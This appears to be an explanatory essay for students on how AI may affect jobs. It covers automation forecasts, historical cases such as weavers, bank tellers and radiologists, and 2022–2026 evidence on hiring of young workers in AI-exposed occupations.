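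But the figure doesn't measure how much human work is left. A change that needs one sentence of instruction counts the same as one that takes a person an afternoon to fix. If people were involved in 88 percent of changes but spent a tenth as long on each, the company could make far more changes with the same staff, or the same number of changes with far fewer people.

### Driverless taxis and robots

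None of these tests covers physical work. Driving is one of the physical jobs closest to automation. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, written later that year, put its growth at over 10 percent a month, enough to double the number of rides in about seven months. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* reported Uber's warning that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run". But a driverless-taxi firm still needs people to clean, charge and repair its cars, and driverless cars can't do other physical work, such as carrying furniture upstairs.

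Robots meant for many kinds of work are much further behind. The research firm Omdia estimates that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but a typical one is an arm that repeats a narrow set of movements.

Even if engineers solved the remaining problems tomorrow, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. 80,000 Hours estimates that doing all physical jobs would take about a billion of them, while current production is only in the millions a year. At five million a year, building a billion robots would take 200 years. If output started at that rate and doubled every two years, it would take about 13, ignoring robots that wear out. A plumber may therefore have years between the first robot that can do the job and the arrival of enough robots to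 affect local wages. Software can spread much faster, although it too needs enough compute.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of full automation differ partly because forecasters answer different questions. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, polled experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in April and May 2026. The researcher Ege Erdil gave two estimates in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

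| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Experts, 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Median 2050 |
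| Superforecasters, 2026 | Same as above | Median 2047 |
| Ege Erdil, 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ege Erdil, 2026 | AI rapidly improves until it is better than any human expert, before 2029 | About 20% chance |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are easy to misread because they apply only if the milestone is reached this century. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance of that and, if so, a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The standard for the milestone is also very high. An employer might replace an average accountant with AI long before AI could outperform the top tenth of accountants, and a single difficult occupation could delay the milestone by years.

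Some economists expect much less in the near term. According to Transformer, Daron Acemoglu estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist with only about 5 percent of jobs within ten years. Given the GDPval results, that estimate now looks too low for jobs that AI can heavily assist with, but it could still be about right for jobs that employers hand over completely.

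### Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" got different dates

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the researchers' date for machines doing every occupation is 69 years later than their date for machines doing every task, although the two questions seem to describe almost the same thing. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

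Respondents to both questions were told to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. So whether employers or customers would accept machines doesn't explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the questions made people think of different things. "Every task" may bring to mind short pieces of work like those in GDPval. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider particular ones, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have reminded them of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked. Or they may have thought that a job includes work that isn't on its list of tasks, such as deciding what to do next and noticing when something has gone wrong. We can't tell from the survey which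 explanation is right.

The answers also changed quickly. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. A year later, they were 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Forecasts that move this much in a year, or by decades with a change of wording, are weak evidence for any particular date. The 2023 survey also came before most of the progress that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have measured.

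### How good have forecasters been?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but he still predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 percent by September.

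In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra describes a similar mistake. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest METR horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is close to the 40-hour mark, though METR has since changed its set of tasks.

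This is a reason to think that full automation could come sooner than the median forecasts. But tests of mathematics and software measure what AI is best at, and full automation also requires it to do the tasks it is worst at. Forecasters could underestimate next year's test scores and still be too optimistic about the last few occupations, as Herbert Simon was in 1960. Trusting whichever group has been more accurate lately isn't enough either. Experts have recently been more accurate than superforecasters, but they gave a slightly later date for AI outperforming top professionals in all non-physical work.

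### What a student can take from these dates

Every median date in the table except 2116 falls before today's 18-year-olds are likely to retire, so it would be unwise to assume that full automation is a problem only for later generations. It would be equally unwise to plan for it to happen in 2047, because a forecaster who gives that year as a median thinks full automation is as likely to happen later, or never, as it is to happen by then.

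The dates also apply to the last occupation that machines learn to do. If AI can do all office work by 2050, it will be able to do most office jobs before then, some perhaps much earlier. Someone training as a bookkeeper needs a forecast for bookkeeping, and that date could be decades earlier than the one for all jobs.

Even if students knew when AI would be able to do a job, they also wouldn't know when the job would disappear. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) found that the US occupations in which AI's abilities had grown most had not lost employment overall by mid-2026, though they employed fewer young people.

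For a particular career, recent test results are often more useful than a forecast date for full automation. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, and seldom masters a narrow group of tasks suddenly. If so, people who do such work should usually see AI improving at their tasks before it can do them well. An aspiring animator, for example, can watch the sample advertisement that Fable 5 made for the Remote Labor Index. It is smoother than earlier models' attempts, but a client would not have accepted it.

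Today's results are a much weaker guide to what AI will be able to do when a student graduates. Over a three-year degree, METR's horizon will grow about a thousandfold if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, or about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months.

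## Why have so many jobs survived the automation of their tasks?

In the past, jobs often didn't disappear as fast as their tasks were automated, so AI's rapid progress on office tasks doesn't necessarily mean that office jobs will disappear just as rapidly. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that power looms took over 98 percent of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers rose. A job can survive because lower prices increase sales, because the remaining tasks become more valuable, or because one badly done task would spoil the rest. When it doesn't survive, new kinds of work may replace it.

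### How cheaper cloth created work for weavers

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out when automation increases employment in an industry. Let A be the amount of cloth a worker makes in an hour, and w the hourly wage. If competition keeps the price close to the cost of labour, a yard costs p = w/A. Customers buy D(p) yards at that price, so the industry needs

L = D(p)/A

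hours of labour. A better loom raises A, so each yard takes less work, but it also lowers the price, so people buy more. Employment rises if a 1 percent fall in price increases sales by more than 1 percent, and falls if it increases them by less. During the nineteenth century, productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth a hundredfold. Leaving trade aside, that would have required more than three times as much labour.

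Falling prices can't keep raising demand forever. People who own one shirt may buy another when the price halves, and later buy curtains, but people with full wardrobes buy little more. Bessen's model therefore predicts that employment will first rise and then fall as productivity grows. American mills employed over 300,000 production workers making broadwoven cloth in 1958, but only 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains some of the loss, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in such industries to technology and changing demand.

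The effect of cheaper AI-assisted services on jobs will also depend on how much unmet demand there is. Many tenants who would never pay a lawyer $300 to check a lease might pay $20. But a small company needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap they become.

### Bank tellers, cash machines and smartphones

American banks began installing cash machines (ATMs) in the 1970s. A transaction cost a bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in the average urban branch fell from about 21 to 13. Branches were now cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and other services.

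The new branches can't fully explain why teller jobs survived, although economists often use this story to show that automation can preserve jobs. With 43 percent more branches and 13 tellers in each instead of 21, urban banks would have employed about 11 percent fewer tellers. Bessen's starting figure of 20 still implies a fall of 7 percent. Total teller employment didn't fall, so something else must have helped. David Autor, whom Oks quotes, notes that deregulation, as well as ATMs, allowed banks to open more branches.

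The number of full-time bank tellers in the US peaked at 342,000 in 2007 and was still 338,000 in 2008, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026). It fell to 163,000 by 2023, then rose to 183,000 in 2025. The financial crisis doesn't explain most of the decline, since there were still 332,000 tellers in 2010 and the number kept falling after banks recovered.

Oks blames the smartphone for the decline in teller jobs. ATMs took over some of a teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch for others. Mobile banking gave them much less reason to come. Like the electric streetlights that replaced lamplighters, it made many of the old tasks unnecessary instead of copying them. The United States had over 90,000 branches at the peak around 2010 and has lost roughly 20,000 since, according to the Richmond Fed. In *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributes the decline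 in teller jobs to online banking. It projects that the number of these jobs, including part-time ones, will fall by another 13 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 339,200 to 294,500.

### Which tasks are left?

Even when a job survives, it may pay less. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two occupations whose routine tasks computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell by 32 percent, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their average hourly wage rose by 39 percent after inflation, from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose by 175 percent, from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their wage fell by 13 percent, from $14.30 to $12.43.

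Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the expertise that the remaining tasks require. They assume that each worker must do all the tasks left in the job, so the hardest task determines who is qualified. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that required training. Fewer people could do the job, so it paid more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the pricing and record-keeping that had required training, and left counting and stocking. Many more people could do those tasks, so wages fell.

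The same task can be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a minor task for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant. An AI proofreader would save the professor time but could make the assistant's training less valuable.

To test the theory, they compared the tasks listed for 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by the words in the task descriptions, treating rare words associated with a particular field as signs of specialised knowledge. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's required expertise was associated with an 18 percent rise in wages. When the required expertise rose, employment in the occupation tended to fall, and vice versa.

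The changes in pay and employment in the two clerical jobs have other possible explanations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them. If employers then dismissed the least skilled clerks first, the average wage would have risen even without raises for those who stayed. Online shopping probably increased demand for inventory clerks. But higher demand alone should have raised their pay, so the fall in their pay is better evidence for the expertise theory.

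Automation's effect on an occupation can also reverse. Amazon's inventory systems took much of the thinking out of warehouse work. Its robots are now taking over the physical work, and Autor and Thompson say this could reduce the number of jobs but make those that remain more technical and better paid.

### One weak link can spoil the product

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, even though almost every other part worked. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the O-ring. In this theory, the qualities of different tasks multiply, so one very bad result ruins the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to jobs. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well.

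A simplified version shows how this can protect a worker. Suppose a job has four tasks and the worker has 40 hours a week. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality 12, while a worker who divides the week evenly does each at quality 10.

| Tasks done by machine | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
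|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 28,444 |
| 2 | 20 | 57,600 |
| 3 | 40 | 69,120 |
| 4 | none | 20,736 |

The machine can do every task better than the worker originally did, but replacing the worker completely would cut output by 70 percent from its highest level, because a worker who spends all week on the last task does it at quality 40, compared with the machine's 12. The worker now adds 48,384 units of output, compared with 10,000 before there were any machines, so an employer could afford to pay more. How many other people could do that last task determines whether the employer would have to.

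An exposure score would count all four tasks as automatable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, scores that add them up overstate how many workers AI will displace.

They also find that employers may automate several tasks at once, even if machines improve gradually. Suppose each machine in the example costs the equivalent of 20,000 units of output. One machine would add only 18,444 units, so the firm wouldn't buy just one. Two machines would add 47,600 units and cost 40,000, so the firm would buy both. A worker might therefore see nothing change for years and then lose half the job's tasks at once.

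The order of tasks can matter too, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). If AI can do three steps in a row, a person may need to check the work only once. If human steps come between them, someone has to hand the work to the AI and take it back each time.

The last task in the example is safe from automation only until the machine's quality exceeds 40. The real threshold is probably lower, because spending four times as long on a task rarely makes the result four times better. If extra time could never raise the worker's quality above 15, the machine would only need to exceed 15.

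### Why are there still radiologists?

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. By 2025, US regulators had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, but training programmes were offering a record 1,208 positions, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The average US radiologist earned $520,000 that year, 48 percent more than in 2015, according to figures quoted by Gans. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that there were more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier, and that Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly.

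One explanation is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person* cites a small study from 2013 in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading scans. They spent the rest talking to patients and other medical staff, and training people. But this doesn't guarantee their jobs. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals could manage with 36 percent fewer radiologists. The number of cases would have to rise by about 56 percent to keep them all busy.

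AI doesn't seem to have saved radiologists much time. The average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day in early 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024, according to a study cited by the company Marit Health in *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent*. These figures wouldn't reflect any improvement in accuracy or increase in the difficulty of the scans. Still, they suggest that radiologists have kept their jobs largely because AI hasn't yet taken over reading scans, rather than because the job survived the automation of that task.

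The shortage of radiologists also has causes unrelated to AI. Experts who spoke to CNN cited an ageing population and greater demand for scans. According to Marit Health, training positions in radiology grew by only 33 percent between 2010 and 2025, compared with 69 percent across all medical specialties. Gans adds that regulation has slowed the adoption of AI.

Some AI systems can now measure tumours, flag urgent scans and suggest diagnoses. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Kay Wu (2026) argues that radiologists must still learn to interpret scans themselves, because they can't safely delegate a task unless they can tell when the machine is wrong. That is a good reason to keep training them while people still need to check for AI's mistakes, but it would be weaker if AI became reliable enough for hospitals to use without that check. Hinton's forecast was badly wrong about the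 first ten years, but we can infer little from those years about what would happen to radiologists if AI became that reliable.

### When is it cheaper to automate only part of a task?

Employers may also keep people because automating the last part of a task costs too much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that each improvement in an AI model's accuracy tends to cost more than the last. A firm should stop paying for improvements when the next one would cost more than the labour it saves, and leave the remaining cases to people.

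Suppose a factory spends $200,000 a year on workers who check parts for defects. It can choose one of three AI systems and either pay for it alone or split the cost equally with other factories that have the same needs. The table gives each factory's yearly saving.

| Share of checking done by AI | Yearly cost of system | Saving if one factory pays | Saving if 10 share | Saving if 100 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
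| 80% | $30,000 | $130,000 | $157,000 | $159,700 |
| 95% | $80,000 | $110,000 | $182,000 | $189,200 |
| 100% | $500,000 | −$300,000 | $150,000 | $195,000 |

A factory that pays for the AI alone saves most by automating 80 percent of the checking. If ten factories share the cost, each saves most by automating 95 percent, and if a hundred share it, each saves most by replacing all of its checkers, even though the AI hasn't improved.

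Li and colleagues estimated these costs for 420 real visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts. If each firm paid for its own system, automation would be worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for such tasks. Most of the saving would come from partial automation. If all the firms with the same task shared a system, the percentage would rise sharply, and firms that adopted it would typically automate most of the task.

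Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their own results on sharing costs among customers make this less certain. AI companies already sell the same general models to millions of customers, which spreads development costs much more widely than building a system for one factory. Partial automation will last only where the final improvements remain expensive even when shared among many customers, or where each workplace needs its own system.

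### New kinds of work

When a job does disappear, related work sometimes grows. Bessen notes that desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers but increased the number of graphic designers. Automated phone systems reduced the need for switchboard operators, while companies hired more receptionists. Some new work is in different fields. Autor and Thompson point out that US statistical agencies didn't recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018.

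New work can keep total employment up without helping the people who lost the old jobs. Autor and Thompson observe that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. They also warn that new expertise may not appear quickly enough to make up for what AI displaces. In Britain, factories quickly wiped out many handloom weavers' workshops after 1815, and working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising.

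Even people who stay in a growing field can struggle to keep up. Graphic designers had to learn to design for the web and then for phones, often without much help from schools or employers. Bessen found in 2015 that the best-paid tenth of designers had done well, while the median wage had stagnated for thirty years.

New occupations also employ people only if they include work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. This condition was easy to meet when each machine could do only a few things. Anton Korinek argues that machines could learn new jobs faster than people, which would apply to the new occupations as well as the old ones.

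### The last human task

Higher demand protects workers only while each unit of output still requires some human labour. If machines do 98 percent of the work, output must grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of people employed, and if they do 99.9 percent, it must grow a thousandfold. If they do all of it, no increase in demand will bring the jobs back. According to a World Economic Forum article (2016), automating part of a job can increase employment, but automating all of it necessarily reduces employment in that job.

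Dependence between tasks isn't enough by itself to preserve human work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines become more productive as they gather data. Even if the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy moves towards full automation as long as machines' productivity at every task can grow without limit. That is a strong assumption, since some tasks may never produce enough data.

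Workers may get little warning from their pay before AI replaces them. Silicon Continent describes how AI can make a junior customer-support agent more productive by giving her senior colleagues' knowledge. Her work can become more valuable until the AI can do the job without her, and then lose its value. Laws and cautious employers can postpone that point. But good pay and plenty of vacancies show only that people are needed for now, as they did for bank tellers in 2007.

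## What has AI done to employment so far?

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. But since late 2022, employers seem to have hired fewer young people for the office jobs that AI is best at. Economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to AI.

### The whole US economy

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*), when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, its lowest since January 2025, partly because the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The number of unemployed people fell over the year from 7.8 million to 6.9 million (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report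 means for workers in 2027*). Judging by these figures, the number of people with jobs hardly changed over the year, even though the unemployment rate fell.

These totals are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. Unemployment can stay low even when the economy creates few jobs, because fewer immigrants are arriving and the workforce is ageing. Investment in AI also creates jobs, which can offset losses in offices. Rainey links this investment to growth in manufacturing, which gained 13,000 jobs in November.

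Total employment can also stay the same while hiring falls. Suppose a firm with 100 employees usually loses 20 people a year and hires 20 replacements. If only 10 leave and it hires 10, it still has 100 employees and has dismissed nobody, but it has half as many openings for people seeking their first job. Heather Long, an economist whom Rainey quotes, describes the US labour market in 2026 as "low hire, low fire".

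### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. The paper tracks full-time staff at the same set of firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by AI exposure and divides them into five groups.

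They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the same exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent.

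The table shows what happened for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 at these firms in November 2022.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 |
| Three less exposed groups | 43 | 47 |
| All | 100 | 98 |

For every hundred young workers, the exposed occupations lost about six and the others gained four, so total employment in this age group hardly changed. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results monthly, this age group made up only 7.4 percent of the sample in 2022. Losing six in every hundred of them lowers total employment by less than half a percent, which is easy to miss in a national jobs report.

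The 19 percent figure compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in others, so it may exaggerate the harm to young people. Someone who becomes a care worker instead of a programmer lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second, so the comparison counts that person's choice twice.

The decline came mainly from reduced hiring. Young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been replacing young staff with AI, the exposed occupations should have had more departures. Base pay also changed little with exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the highly paid exposed jobs.

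Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people delegate tasks to its Claude models or use them for help. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where delegation was one standard deviation more common. The difference shrank steadily with age. Young people's employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where workers mostly used AI for help. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why higher interest rates, for example, would hurt only beginners in jobs where people delegate tasks to Claude.

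### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which can be taught from text, better than it replaces tacit knowledge. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little practical experience. An accounting graduate knows the depreciation rules, which a language model can state too, but an accountant with twenty years' experience may also know which client tends to forget about invoices.

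To test this, they scored each occupation on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score depended on the education a job requires and on formally taught subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score depended on work experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching people and settling conflicts. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher codified scores, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those with higher tacit scores.

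The finding about tacit knowledge is more robust than the one about codified knowledge. It holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, while the codified finding is no longer statistically significant. Because the codified score is partly based on education, it is hard to tell whether young people are losing out because AI can supply the knowledge they learned or because some other problem is affecting graduates.

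Individual occupations mostly fit the theory. The dashboard shows that employment has fallen sharply among the youngest software developers and customer service workers but has grown among older workers in both jobs. Among home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, employment has grown fastest for the youngest workers.

### Doubts about the payroll figures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. To test other explanations, they compared employment growth in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records going back to 2018, and allowed for other differences between the occupations.

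| Difference taken into account | Gap in growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Allowing for education changes the estimate most, but there are two possible reasons. The pandemic may have left young graduates less well prepared, so employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. In that case, 18 points would overstate AI's effect. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, its effect should appear in jobs that employ many graduates, and allowing for education would hide part of it. The last estimate, 8 points, is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. Poor preparation can't be the whole explanation, because exposed occupations where fewer than 30 percent of staff have degrees also lost young workers.

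Part of the pattern began before ChatGPT's release. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by November 2022. The remaining 17 are harder to dismiss because they took relative employment in the most exposed occupations well below its pre-pandemic level.

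The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error, and about 13 points in ADP's payroll records. The gap is similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records. The results differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that ADP's sample includes few firms with under ten employees. If young people are joining small firms instead of large ones, ADP's records would show their employment falling even if the total hadn't changed.

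So the 19 percent figure is good evidence about office work at the larger firms in the sample, but much weaker evidence about the whole economy. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, which provides some support.

### Interest rates and remote work

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and they can save money by not hiring. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2026 study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in AI-exposed occupations. They also found that the decline began before ChatGPT's release, which means ChatGPT can't have caused it. Morgan Frank and colleagues found much the same.

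Interest rates explain the later widening of the gap less well, since it continued long after rates peaked. Jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, also tend to have low AI exposure, although the measure of sensitivity used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues mostly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss some of the effect on office work. According to the Stanford dashboard, with the broadest set of controls the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the earlier part probably had other causes. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that AI was much better and more widely used by then. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the decline since 2024 than of the decline in 2022.

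Remote work is another possible cause of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026), estimate that it explains 64 percent of the rise. Managers find it harder to train and mentor beginners from a distance, so firms with remote staff may prefer experienced people. Fox 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates* reports that the pattern held when the researchers accounted for AI.

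The effects of AI and remote work are difficult to separate because most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. In ADP's records, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Employment of young people also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that allowing for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records and still found the link, so the results probably differ because of the data. Remote work could also explain most of the rise in graduate unemployment but little of the payroll gap, since a person missing from one occupation may be working in another.

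### Are graduates out of work?

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment should have jumped in the summer of 2026, when a new class left college and AI was in wide use. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests for such a jump using a monthly government survey. It compares unemployment in June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years, among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education.

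Unemployment among young graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work recently, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

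These results are consistent with the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to write software but works in a shop is employed, but is missing from ADP's count of young programmers. Someone who stays at university because they can't find a job isn't in Fairlie and Wu's figures either. *Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, gives some idea of how common such compromises are. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree has risen only slightly in three years, and employment has grown in the occupations that young graduates tend to enter. Still, SIEPR puts the unemployment rate of recent graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

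Studies of workers of all ages also find little effect. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, according to SIEPR. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI and employment. But averages like these would change little even if the payroll study were right about 22-year-olds.

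The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) compares job advertisements for occupations more and less exposed to AI since ChatGPT's release. It finds little sign of a separate decline due to AI, although hiring has slowed overall. Advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring because AI makes them easier to write and employers may post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

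### What employers report

In the New York Fed's 2026 survey of businesses in its region, more than 60 percent of service firms used AI, up from 40 percent a year earlier, and about half of manufacturers did, up from 26 percent. Layoffs due to AI remained uncommon. Some firms had reduced hiring because of AI and others had hired people to help them use it, but firms most often responded by retraining existing staff. Within most firms, only a small share of workers used AI much, which may be why so little had changed.

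Companies that announce layoffs increasingly blame AI. Brookings advises scepticism, because a chief executive would rather attribute job cuts to AI than admit to overhiring after the pandemic. In a Census Bureau survey cited by SIEPR, only 5 percent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. SIEPR also cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years. Firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, however, so the study doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

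### Denmark and Britain

Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on Danish workers' use of AI to records of their employers. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. Similarly, in the American payroll records, people who already had jobs mostly kept them at similar pay.

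In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink found that hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI had fallen, as it had in the United States. The decline began in 2022, when AI could do much less than it can now, so the same objection about timing applies.

### What the figures can tell us about the long run

Employment data show that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the end of 2026. It is too early to judge Dario Amodei's 2025 warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment, because he allowed up to five years for it to happen. The unemployment forecasts for 2027 that Carbonaro reports are far lower, ranging from about 4.1 percent (J.P. Morgan) to 4.5 percent (the Congressional Budget Office).

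The figures are much less useful for later decades because they measure what employers have done with AI, not what it will be able to do. The payroll study ends in June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and the Census Bureau estimated that only about 20 percent of US firms were using AI. Brookings warns that even sound conclusions about today's models could soon be obsolete.

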